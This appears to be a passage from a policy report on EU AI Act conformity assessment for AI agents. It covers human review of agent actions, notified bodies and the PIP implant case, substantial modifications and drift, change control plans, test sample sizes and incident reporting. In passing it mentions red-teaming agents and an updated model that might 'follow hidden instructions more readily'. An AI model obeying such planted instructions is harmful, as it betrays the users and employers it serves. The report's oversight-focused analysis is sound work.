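**Review during an action** suits the hospital's drug-pump agent, since a nurse can watch the patient and intervene as the dose changes. But stopping the pump may not be safe, because some patients would be in danger without the drug. A test would have to include the handover and measure how long the nurse takes to gain competent control. Live review is almost useless for the recruitment agent's emails, because 340 rejections can go out within seconds.

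**Review after an action** can reveal problems that nobody would see in a single case, such as a lower shortlisting rate for women across 50 vacancies. The employer can also make more actions reversible by delaying them. If the mail server holds each rejection for 24 hours, a recruiter can still cancel it the next morning.

In tasks with many steps, a single approval at the end often comes too late. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early mistake could otherwise spread and force them to start again. For instance, if an agent misreads a job advert, the recruiter should find out before the agent has ranked all the candidates.

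But every extra approval adds to the workload. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants agents to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This would save attention for the most important decisions, provided the system can recognise them. An agent that is confidently wrong about a candidate would not refer the case. The recruitment company could therefore require approval for all rejections, leave most calendar changes to the agent, and have the recruiter also review a random sample of the agent's confident decisions.

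## Using a notified body: capacity, competence and the medical device record

The recruitment company decides for itself whether its recruiters catch enough of the agent's errors, but some other providers have to convince a notified body. The security agent that searches camera recordings for faces needs one while most of the harmonised standards are missing, and the hospital agent that adjusts a drug pump needs one under medical device law. An outside review can only help if the notified body has time for the work and employs people who know how to test an agent, and even then they might do little more than read the file. Europe has used notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s, long enough to see how such a system can fail.

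### How a company becomes a notified body

Most notified bodies are private companies, and the providers they assess pay their fees. A company that wants to become one applies to its country's notifying authority, a public authority that examines applicants and monitors them afterwards. The authority may notify only applicants that meet the requirements of Article 31, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), a copy of the Act's original text.

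Article 31, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and to have had no part in designing the system it assesses. The body needs staff who have experience with the relevant types of AI system and know the Act's requirements. Outside experts may do some of the work, but the body's own staff must be able to judge the results.

Applicants usually prove their competence through accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks them against an international standard. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, explains that the choice of standard matters because a company accredited only to audit management systems has not shown that it can assess a technical system. For the AI Act's own procedure, the European association of accreditation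 bodies therefore prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for companies that certify products, though this preference is not binding. Where a product law relies instead on the standard for management system auditors, the association usually adds a requirement that the auditors know the product.

A company can also apply without accreditation, but it must then give the authority all the documents needed to verify that it meets Article 31 (Article 29, as published by Springlex, 2024).

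If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page from Germany's network regulator, explains that only a company that has been notified in this way may carry out assessments under the AI Act. Under Article 30, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the company is accredited, and two months if it relied on other documents. The Commission gives each notified body a number and keeps a public list of them, according to the European Commission's *Article 35* page.

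### Why the first bodies were slow to appear

The rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025. Member states had until the same day to name their notifying and market surveillance authorities, but by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Even a testing company with excellent staff in one of those six countries might have had nobody to apply to, unless an existing authority for product law had taken on the task.

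This delay also makes it easy to overestimate how many notified bodies exist. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a large testing company, announced that it was the first to be accredited under the Act for biometric AI. Its accreditation covers systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions or sort people into categories, and the announcement describes DEKRA as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" for all three. But accreditation only supports an application for notification and cannot replace it. DEKRA's accreditation came from the Dutch Accreditation Council, and three months later the Netherlands still had only a draft law to name its notifying authorities.

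A count of accredited companies will therefore be higher than a count of notified bodies. Before it signs a contract, the security company should check that its assessor is on the Commission's list and that the entry covers remote identification. A certificate from a company that is accredited but not notified would not allow the security company to sell the agent.

### Shortcuts for existing bodies

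The July 2026 amendments to the Act were meant to speed up the process for companies that already assess other products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) contains three changes that affect how notified bodies start work.

A company can apply for designation under the AI Act and a product law together, with one combined assessment. If it works under several product laws, it has to apply only once for the AI Act. However, the combined procedure is available only where the product law also provides for it. BSI Group (2026), which runs a notified body for medical devices, pointed out in a position paper on the draft that the medical device regulation had no such option. Device bodies can therefore use the combined procedure only if that regulation is changed, though they can still reuse documents from their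 existing designation.

**Temporary powers.** Bodies already notified under product law may assess high-risk AI in the products that law covers before they are designated under the AI Act, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. The AI rules for products apply only from 2 August 2028, so if the power does end after 18 months, it will expire six months before anyone is required to have such an assessment.

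Early assessments could still be useful, because a manufacturer could have its certificate ready in time. But the amended article sets a deadline for applications and does not specify when the power ends. A body that applied in January 2028 and was still waiting in August might not know whether it could continue its assessments.

The power also applies only if authorities checked the body's independence, integrity and staff competence when they notified it under product law. This condition is hard to interpret. BSI Group notes that authorities checked whether device bodies' staff could assess medical devices, since the AI Act did not exist at the time. Hardly any device body would qualify on a strict reading, while a generous one would allow people whom nobody has examined on AI to assess the drug-pump agent.

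BSI Group would earn money from these assessments, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It wanted authorities to treat designation under the AI Act as an extension of its existing designation and to examine only the new skills. That seems reasonable, because checking its independence again would take time and reveal little. It also admitted that the new skills needed checking, which makes its point about competence more credible than if it had only asked for permission to start.

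If the security company had also trained the general-purpose model inside its agent, the AI Office would generally be responsible for assessing the agent before it was sold. The draft law would have allowed the Office to delegate such assessments to notified bodies. The final version requires the Commission to delegate them, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if a body does the work badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

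This arrangement could weaken a long-standing conflict of interest. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for leaving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A provider that chooses its own assessor can avoid one known for asking difficult questions. Here the Commission chooses the assessor, which therefore has less reason to please the provider. BSI Group asked for clear criteria for that choice, but the amended article contains none.

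### What does the code for agentic AI prove?

A notified body may assess only the kinds of system listed in its designation. The new Annex XIV sets out codes for these kinds in three groups, covering the product, the biometric use and the technology. The table shows how the codes might apply to the two agents.

| Group | Security agent | Drug-pump agent |
|---|---|---|
| Product law (AIP) | None | AIP 0111, medical devices |
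| Biometric use (AIB) | AIB 0201, identification at a distance | None |
| Technology (AIH) | AIH 0301, generative AI, and perhaps AIH 0401 | AIH 0301, and perhaps AIH 0401 |

AIH 0401 covers systems based on "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Read literally, this may exclude most agents, because AIH 0301 already covers systems based on general-purpose AI models, and nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on such models.

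The legislators probably did not intend that, or they would have had little reason to mention agents. A notifying authority could reasonably require both codes, so that a body would need experience with both language models and systems that act. But another country's authority could accept AIH 0301 alone. Because a notified body's certificate is valid throughout the EU, a provider could then take its agent to a body that had never tested an agent.

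According to a recital, the three groups of codes ensure that notified bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess. The codes can only record a decision about competence, and Annex XIV does not describe how an authority should reach that decision. It also does not separate agents from other emerging technologies, so a company might earn AIH 0401 by showing experience with a very different new method.

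To assess the security agent, a notified body's staff would have to build a simulated camera system and alarm, attack the agent, run an experiment with guards, and recognise when the provider's repeated runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Few people have all these skills, and experts in attacking AI systems can often earn more at the companies that build them.

Like any other assessor, the notifying authority can read the applicant's training records and written procedures, or it can watch the applicant work. For example, the authority could prepare a security agent with 20 known faults and give the applicant two weeks to assess it. Five of the faults might be visible in the technical documentation, such as test recordings that also appear in the training data. The other 15 would appear only when the agent runs. For instance, the agent might send alerts to the wrong guard post, or search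 an old version of the database after a connection fails.

An applicant that found the first five and none of the others would have shown that it can review a file. If another applicant found 14 of the 20, the authority would know much more about both than it could learn from their staff's certificates. Testing laboratories already do something similar. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, expects them to compare their results with those of other laboratories, for instance by measuring identical samples.

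Such an exercise would be expensive to prepare, and the faults would have to change before applicants learned them from one another. But a single exercise could serve every country. The Commission may also clarify what it expects. A document on IPEX, a website where Europe's parliaments exchange information, lists guidelines on the competence and designation of assessment bodies.

### What happened when medical device bodies had to requalify

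The EU has already made medical device notified bodies qualify again under stricter rules. The regulation it adopted in 2017 required more evidence from manufacturers and more expertise from notified bodies, each of which needed a new designation before it could issue certificates under the new rules.

In the early 2010s there were about 80 notified bodies for medical devices. When the new regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, about 20 had been designated under it. The number reached 36 by January 2023 and passed 50 in 2025. The decline also had other causes. Authorities had tightened their supervision after a scandal over breast implants, some weaker bodies had already withdrawn, and British bodies lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU.

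The remaining notified bodies could not keep up with applications. In its January 2023 proposal to postpone the deadlines, the Commission reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Bodies commonly needed 13 to 18 months to issue a certificate, and 17,095 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire between January and May 2024.

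Manufacturers were partly to blame for this. Many applied late or sent in incomplete files, and an application submitted in September could hardly have led to a certificate by October. But hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe.

Legislators gave in within a few months and extended the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided that the manufacturer applied in time and signed an agreement with a notified body. Devices assessed under rules that legislators had judged too weak could stay on sale for up to four and a half more years. When there are too few assessors, authorities can either block good products or let unchecked ones through, and here they mostly did the second.

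The AI Act has already followed part of this pattern, since legislators postponed its high-risk rules partly because the arrangements for assessment were late. If an AI assessment also takes 13 to 18 months, a provider would need to have applied between June and November 2026 to have a certificate when the biometric rules start on 2 December 2027. For the product rules, it would need to apply between February and July 2027.

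AI assessments could go faster than that. The security agent needs no clinical trial, and far fewer companies sell biometric systems than medical devices. Some providers will already have their agents on sale when the rules start, and so will avoid an assessment for a time. The number of biometric certificates needed on the first day may therefore be modest.

Agents in medical devices are more likely to cause a backlog, because the same notified bodies have to assess them. In 2028, those bodies will be replacing the remaining old certificates, preparing for the AI rules in August and trying to recruit people who understand both medicine and AI. Designating a device body for AI expands what it is allowed to do but doesn't give it more staff. BSI Group warned that a fixed deadline could lead to rushed designations and harm the quality of assessments. It also wanted fixed dates for the high-risk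 rules, because companies would otherwise hesitate to invest in new staff.

### Would device law alone be enough?

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules. The most important change for AI would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, as the July 2026 amendments did with machinery. Most of the Act would then no longer apply to them directly. Unless legislators adopt the proposal, medical devices remain subject to both laws.

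The practical argument for the proposal is that a hospital's drug pump already has to pass a demanding assessment, and notified bodies do not have time to check it against a second set of requirements. Experts in device safety may also be better able than a general AI regulator to judge what happens when a pump gives the wrong dose.

BSI Group opposed moving product laws to Section B, arguing that this would reduce the role of notified bodies and harmonised standards and leave more to later rules for each sector. BSI is itself a notified body, so it has an interest in preserving that role. But notified bodies' powers over the drug-pump agent's data, tests and model come from the AI Act. If devices moved to Section B, patients would depend on equivalent powers being added to device law.

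Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices do not need an outside assessment, even when device law places them in a high-risk class. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products apply only when such an assessment is required, so they do not cover the AI in these devices. One example they give is custom-made software that informs a diagnosis, where a mistake could kill the patient. They call this exclusion a failure of legislative design.

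### How a notified body missed the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. According to its documents, it filled them with medical-grade silicone. In 2010, French authorities found that it had been using cheaper industrial silicone. The company collapsed, and a French court later sent its founder to prison for fraud.

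The implants carried the CE mark. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which examined PIP's quality system and the documents describing the implant's design. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 after doctors removed her implants, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). According to the judgment, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

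Either step might have exposed the fraud. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Chemical analysis of finished implants could have revealed the wrong material directly. Instead, the inspectors made visits that PIP knew about in advance and compared the factory with documents that described a different product.

The 1993 directive on medical devices, then in force, also allowed a notified body to make unannounced visits and carry out tests during them. In the TÜV Rheinland case, the Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records. But if a body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

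This leaves a gap that a dishonest manufacturer can use. A notified body has to look more closely once it becomes suspicious, but a body that reads only well-prepared documents has little reason for suspicion. An honest manufacturer whose factory uses the wrong material by mistake may also have its documents in order.

The Court also held that the directive was meant to protect patients, but that whether they could claim damages from a notified body was a matter for national law. Schmitt lost her case in Germany. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards other women with PIP implants. The threat of such claims can encourage notified bodies to test more, though it is stronger in some countries than in others. Manufacturers also remain liable, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that a CE mark does not protect a provider from claims over a defective product.

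### What changed after PIP, and what the AI Act left out

In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit device manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The 2017 regulation made such visits mandatory, though only once every five years. The notified body must normally use the visit to test a sample of the devices, or of material from the production line, to check that it matches the technical documentation. It can also take samples from the market.

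The AI Act's own procedure for biometric systems is closer to the law under which TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP.

| | Device rules in PIP's time | Device rules now | AI Act, Annex VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | Yes, at intervals the body chose | At least once a year | Yes, with no fixed interval |
| Unannounced visits | Allowed | Required at least every five years | Not mentioned |
| Product tests during audits or visits | Allowed | Required during unannounced visits | Allowed |

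Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VII largely follows a model procedure from the EU's general template for product law. That template lets a notified body make unexpected visits and test products during them. The AI Act keeps the option to test but leaves out the unexpected visits.

Annex VII goes further than the rules in PIP's time in one respect, because it requires a notified body to run its own tests if it finds the provider's unsatisfactory. But this duty also begins only once the body is dissatisfied, and PIP's inspectors saw nothing in its documents that worried them.

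The drug-pump agent is better protected for now because the stricter device rules also apply to it. It nearly lost some protection under the AI Act. The Commission's draft of the 2026 amendments added a check of the provider's quality management system but removed the notified body's powers to examine data and run tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that where a product law relies only on quality assurance, a notified body could then have certified an AI system by auditing the company behind it. BSI Group also objected, because problems such as biased data could have gone unnoticed. The final version included the check and kept the powers.

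Jacobs and colleagues also argue that testing the product alone would be a mistake. A system may change as it learns, or behave in ways that nobody can predict from a single inspection, so an assessor needs to know how the company will notice and respond. They also want continuing surveillance, because it takes time to see whether a company follows its own procedures. The PIP case supports them on this. The inspectors there examined the quality system repeatedly but did not compare it with anything the company could not prepare in advance.

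### Testing an agent like an implant

Some lessons from PIP, such as the value of checking invoices, apply almost directly to agents. If the security company reports 3,000 test runs, and each costs €5 in fees for a rented model, it should have paid about €15,000. A bill for €600 would suggest that it had run only 120. The company might have a good explanation, such as free credit from its supplier, but the notified body would know what to ask. Checking one invoice takes a few minutes, and forging a matching one is riskier than inventing a test result, because the supplier has its own records.

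Unannounced tests also make sense for agents. With warning, a provider could switch off a troublesome tool, instruct the agent to be more careful or direct the assessor to a better version. A notified body could reduce this risk by testing the agent through an ordinary customer account on a day it chooses. Because Annex VII does not require this, the body would have to include it in its contract with the provider. Providers might then choose a notified body that did not insist on surprise tests, which is a good reason to make them compulsory.

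In one way, software is easier to sample than implants. Inspectors need to test several implants because a factory can make a good one and a bad one on the same day, but copies of a program are identical. A notified body can calculate a digital fingerprint of the version it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of a customer's copy. If they match, the body does not need to test hundreds of copies for manufacturing faults. The fingerprint does not cover a model that runs on another company's computers, though, so the supplier would have to guarantee that the model had not changed.

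The parallel with medical devices no longer holds once an agent is in use, because its behaviour can change with each customer's tools and instructions. The silicone in an implant is the same in a laboratory as in a patient's body, so a chemical test in the laboratory shows what is in the patient. How the implant ages depends on the patient, which is why device law also requires clinical evidence, but the material is the same whichever hospital buys it.

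Even if the agent worked equally well everywhere, its errors could have very different effects. Suppose the security agent wrongly matches one in every 1,000 innocent people to someone on a list of suspects. A laboratory test with 10,000 innocent people's faces produces ten false alerts, and the notified body judges this acceptable.

A railway station with 50,000 passengers a day would get about 50 false alerts daily. If one real suspect passes through and the agent flags them, only one alert in 51 is right. The guards would soon expect every alert to be wrong, and might let the suspect through.

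An office with 500 employees would have a different problem. If a false match depends mainly on a person's face, there is about a 39% chance that at least one employee resembles someone on the list. Most such offices would have no false alerts among their staff. In the others, the agent could send guards after the same employee every morning. The laboratory's average error rate would be correct in both places, but neither customer could predict from it how often false alerts would occur.

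Poor light, a badly placed camera or a longer list of suspects could also change the error rate itself. A notified body cannot visit every customer before it issues a certificate, and some will not exist yet. It could instead test the agent in a few very different settings and limit the certificate to conditions like those. For the security agent, the limits might cover the length of the list, the type of camera and the number of alerts each guard has to check.

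After the sale, the notified body could choose several customers at random and recreate their set-ups in its own laboratory. It could play recordings of volunteers through the same software, with the same list length and instructions, and count the false alerts. This would be the nearest equivalent to taking an implant from a hospital shelf. It would cost more than a chemical test, and customers would have to agree to share their settings. The notified body could compare the result with the alerts that guards had rejected in real use, which the provider should already be collecting as part of its post-market monitoring.

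## Keeping the assessment valid when the agent changes

The recruitment company's test results describe version 3.3 of its agent. Within months of the first sale, the model's supplier may offer a newer one, employers may ask for more tools, and the company will want to correct faults. For each change, the company has to decide whether its old evidence still applies.

### When does a change require a new assessment?

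A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as an unplanned change after the sale that affects compliance with the core requirements or alters the intended purpose.

Article 43(4), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, adds an exception for systems that continue to learn after the sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

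The company replaces its model by hand, so it would have to rely on the general words "not foreseen or planned", which do not specify how precise a plan must be. If the company writes in its file only that "we may update the model from time to time", it has foreseen the update but given no information about its effects. The company would be safer meeting the stricter test for learning systems and stating in advance how far performance may change.

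The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product law, has its own test for software. As Nannini and colleagues explain, an update creates a new product if three conditions hold:

- it changes the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate
- the hazard has changed or the risk has increased
- someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service

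Otherwise, the Blue Guide generally treats software updates as maintenance, according to the law firm CMS. The AI Act is stricter than the third condition, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current deployer. Even after a substantial modification, though, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change leaves unaffected, as CERRE points out.

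| What changes | Example | Article 3(23) | Can the provider plan for it? | Blue Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer model replaces the old one | Substantial if it affects compliance, for example by treating women worse | Yes, with tests and limits set in advance | New product if performance changes unexpectedly and risk increases |
| Tools | A seventh tool searches social media | Probably substantial, because it could reveal a candidate's religion | Only for a specific tool the provider has assessed | Probably a new product, because of the new hazard |
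| Memory | The agent remembers approved candidates and favours similar ones | Substantial if it affects compliance, even without an update | Yes; the exception for learning systems fits best here | Hard to apply, because there is no single update |
| Instructions | An employer adds "prefer people who can start immediately" | Depends on the effect on candidates | Yes, if the provider tested the settings it offers | Maintenance if functions and risks stay the same |
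| Users | Managers start using the agent to decide promotions | Substantial, because the purpose changes | Only by assessing promotions from the start | New product if the new function increases risk |

CERRE discusses harder cases, using the example of a retailer that bought a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer might extend the system to every job it advertises, retrain it regularly on the latest 12 months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. Any of these could change who gets an interview, but it is unclear whether they count as substantial. CERRE suggested that the Commission's planned guidelines include lists of examples, as existing EU guidance on medical device software does. CERRE's series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

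For now, the recruitment company has to make this judgement itself, and it has an interest in calling a change minor. The security company, by contrast, must tell its notified body under Annex VII about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the agent needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

Some important changes happen outside the system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide when to alert ward staff. The first system's provider updates the score under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the second system may now miss patients, because its provider tuned it to the old scores.

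The recruitment agent has a similar weakness. Suppose an employer replaces its trained recruiters with temporary staff, and the share of the agent's wrong rejections that staff catch falls from 70% to 40%. If the agent proposes 12 wrong rejections a day, the number that get through doubles from 3.6 to 7.2. The agent itself is unchanged, so this is hard to describe as "a change to an AI system", and the company would have to find it through monitoring.

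### Can an agent that drifts meet the Act?

An agent's behaviour can also change gradually in use, which engineers call drift. Nannini and colleagues distinguish normal adaptation that the provider has assessed, such as choosing between known tools, from two kinds of change that are more troublesome. The agent may continue to learn by updating its model from use, or it may develop behaviour nobody anticipated, for instance because its stored memory grows or it combines tools in new ways.

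They argue that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently be placed on the EU market. A provider that can't distinguish drift from ordinary variation between runs can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment. It therefore can't show that the agent meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, or monitor the agent properly after the sale.

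The conclusion is hard to dispute for untraceable drift, but it is difficult to decide how much a provider must be able to trace. Nannini and colleagues want the agent's choice of tools, memory updates and rules to be "replayable", but an agent that chooses its words partly at random will not repeat a run exactly. A more realistic aim is to restore the agent to an earlier state, run it many times and compare the results with its current behaviour. To do this, the provider needs a record of the model version, instructions, tools and memory at that time.

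Nannini and colleagues recommend saving such snapshots at set intervals, comparing behaviour with the results of the first assessment, and setting thresholds that trigger a reassessment. The provider also needs a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial.

The recruitment company could avoid much of the problem by limiting what the agent can accumulate. If it keeps the model, instructions and tools unchanged and clears the memory after every vacancy, the agent starts its 500th vacancy in the same state as its first. The agent may still do something new because of an unusual application or by chance, but not because it has drifted.

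Data protection law also supports limiting an agent's memory. Nannini and colleagues cite guidance from Spain's data protection authority, which says that agents' memory should be separate for each user and task, kept only for a strictly limited time, and erasable. The guidance also advises against letting an agent without human oversight combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. The recruitment agent combines all three, so it would need the recruiter's approval even with a limited memory.

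Limiting memory makes the agent less useful. It would forget, for example, that a manager never holds interviews on Fridays. The company could store such preferences as settings that the recruiter can see and change. These settings are much easier to test than a memory the agent writes for itself.

Two sources of change would remain. The supplier might alter the rented model without warning, so the company should regularly rerun the agent on a fixed set of vacancies. Applications also change, and if most candidates start using language models to write them, the agent may become worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones. Restrictions are also less effective for an agent whose value depends on a long memory, or for several agents that influence one another. Nannini and colleagues' argument is strongest for these systems, and they note that there is not yet a validated way to measure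 drift in multi-agent systems.

### When is a changed system still the same system?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* draws on the philosophy of artefacts to identify an AI system by its function, the commitments it has to meet (such as accuracy and fairness), and how well it meets them. A later version is the same system only if all three stay the same.

The paper's example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of disease among older patients, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how it explains its results. Hospital engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. By the paper's criteria, the new fairness rules and explanations alter the system's commitments, so the clinicians are right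 unless the provider had planned the changes.

The recruitment company should not judge an update by its accuracy alone. If a new model finds 17 of the 20 best candidates instead of 16 but treats women worse, the company should not consider the update routine.

Requiring exactly the same level of performance is too strict, because two tests of an unchanged agent can give different results. For each commitment, the company needs a range within which it will treat results as equivalent. The paper proposes summarising performance in one overall level, but this could hide an increase in misdirected rejections if shortlists improved.

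The same reasoning applies to copies in use at the same time. If 200 employers each use a copy that builds up its own memory, the company can't assume that test results from one copy hold for the other 199. Clearing the memory also helps because it keeps the copies alike.

### Planning changes in advance

The United States has a more developed way to handle planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer can use a **predetermined change control plan** to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise certain future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

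The FDA accepted such a plan in 2020 for software that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them
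- an impact assessment, which weighs their benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks

The recruitment company could write a short plan of this kind for its technical documentation.

| Part | Draft for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Replace the model with a newer one from the same supplier; reword instructions to correct a fault. New tools, stored memory and new uses are outside the plan. |
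| Protocol | Repeat the tests of shortlists, equal treatment, and messages and bookings, with the original thresholds. Compare failure rates with version 3.3 on at least 1,140 new vacancies. Attack the email block again. If any test fails, do not release the update. Keep the old version ready for use. |
| Impact | A better model may still treat some groups worse or follow hidden instructions more readily. Report results for each group and check the combined effect of all updates since version 3.3. |

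The company has to compare each update with version 3.3, because small increases in the failure rate can add up. If it compared each update only with the one before and accepted an increase of up to half a percentage point, the failure rate could rise from 2% to 5% after six updates, even though every update passed.

The American system depends on the FDA reviewing the plan before the manufacturer uses it. Under internal control, the recruitment company would write, approve and apply its own plan. A vague plan could let the company avoid new assessments for years, and outsiders might not read the plan until something went wrong. The definition of substantial modification would be much harder to abuse if the Commission's guidelines required a plan to include thresholds and a rule for rejecting an update.

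### How many runs does it take to compare two versions?

Suppose version 3.3 ranks at least one candidate without opening an attached certificate in 2% of vacancies. With a new model, the true rate is 4%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The number of runs it needs for each version is approximately

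*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,140

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The difference between the two rates is squared, so detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many runs, or somewhat fewer because the rates would be lower. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so the company should use a different vacancy for each run.

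| | 100 runs per version | 1,140 runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, old and new version | 2 and 4 | 23 and 46 |
| Chance of detecting the rise | About 13% | 80% |
| Chance that the new version has no more failures than the old | About 27% | Under 1% |
| Cost at €8 per run | €1,600 | €18,240 |

With only 100 runs per version, the company would probably miss the doubling. The 13% chance of detection is a little too high, because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact test would detect the rise only about 4% of the time. In more than a quarter of such tests, the worse version would look at least as good as the old one.

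If 200 employers each fill 50 vacancies a year, the missed rise would affect another 200 vacancies annually. The testers could accurately report "no statistically significant difference", which might reassure an assessor who did not check the number of runs.

The company should therefore report how large a rise in the failure rate its test could have missed. If each version fails in 2 of its 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes rises of up to about 4 percentage points. With 1,140 runs per version and the same failure rates, it includes rises of up to about 1.2 points. The company can decide in advance how large a rise it would tolerate and release the update only if the whole interval is below that limit.

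### Monitoring the agent after the sale

Post-market monitoring under Article 72 continues throughout the system's lifetime and includes data from deployers. The provider must have a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

The EU's amending regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring apply. The Commission was previously due to adopt a binding template, but legislators dropped it so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisations. This makes sense for fields as different as recruitment and border control, but authorities will find it harder to compare two providers' results if each measures something different.

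Monitoring can provide some of the runs that are expensive in a laboratory. The 200 employers fill about 190 vacancies a week, and a program could search the logs for certificates the agent never opened. If the company gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of vacancies, it would have 1,140 vacancies for each version in about 12 weeks. It should do this only after the new version has passed its laboratory tests, because failures would affect real candidates. CERRE notes that providers commonly run such split tests, but it is unclear when the Act treats them as testing and when it treats them as placing a new version on the market.

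Logs do not show every kind of failure. When the agent rejects a good candidate, that person usually disappears from the employer's records, and nobody learns that the agent was wrong. A monitoring plan that counted only complaints and software faults would miss most of these errors. To find them, the company could pay recruiters to reread a random sample of rejected applications each month.

### Reporting serious incidents

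Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. Osborne Clarke's copy defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

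The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system is linked, or reasonably likely to be linked, to it. The report is generally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office instead.

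A hospital would notice quickly if its agent gave a patient the wrong dose. Discrimination in hiring may be visible only in statistics from hundreds of vacancies, and a company that never compares men's and women's results may never learn of an incident. A provider that monitors carefully could therefore report more incidents than one that hardly monitors at all. Authorities should be cautious about treating few reports as evidence of a good agent.

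After an incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For the recruitment agent, this means saving the model version, instructions, memory and logs before correcting anything. If the supplier withdraws the model a week later, the company may be unable to reproduce the failure, so its contract should guarantee access for longer.

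### Agents sold before the rules apply

Article 111 exempts agents already on sale before the application date unless their design changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of agents intended for public authorities, such as a town council that hires staff, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the Official Journal of the European Union.

The rule suits a machine that stays the same for ten years better than an agent whose provider updates it every month. A recital to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the provider has to answer much the same question in both cases. But an older agent may never have had an initial conformity assessment, so there may be no assessed version to compare it with and no plan of permitted changes.

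Suppose the recruitment company releases its agent in November 2027 and replaces the model in March 2028. The agent needs a full assessment before the company can continue to sell it if the new model is a significant design change, but stays outside the rules if the change is routine maintenance. The company would have a reason to describe the change as routine, or to keep an old model with known weaknesses. Suppliers regularly retire old models, which may limit how long the company can keep one.

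A provider that plans to use this exception should still test the agent before the application date and keep the results. Without them, neither the provider nor an authority could tell how much a later update changed the agent.

### Would machine-readable evidence help?

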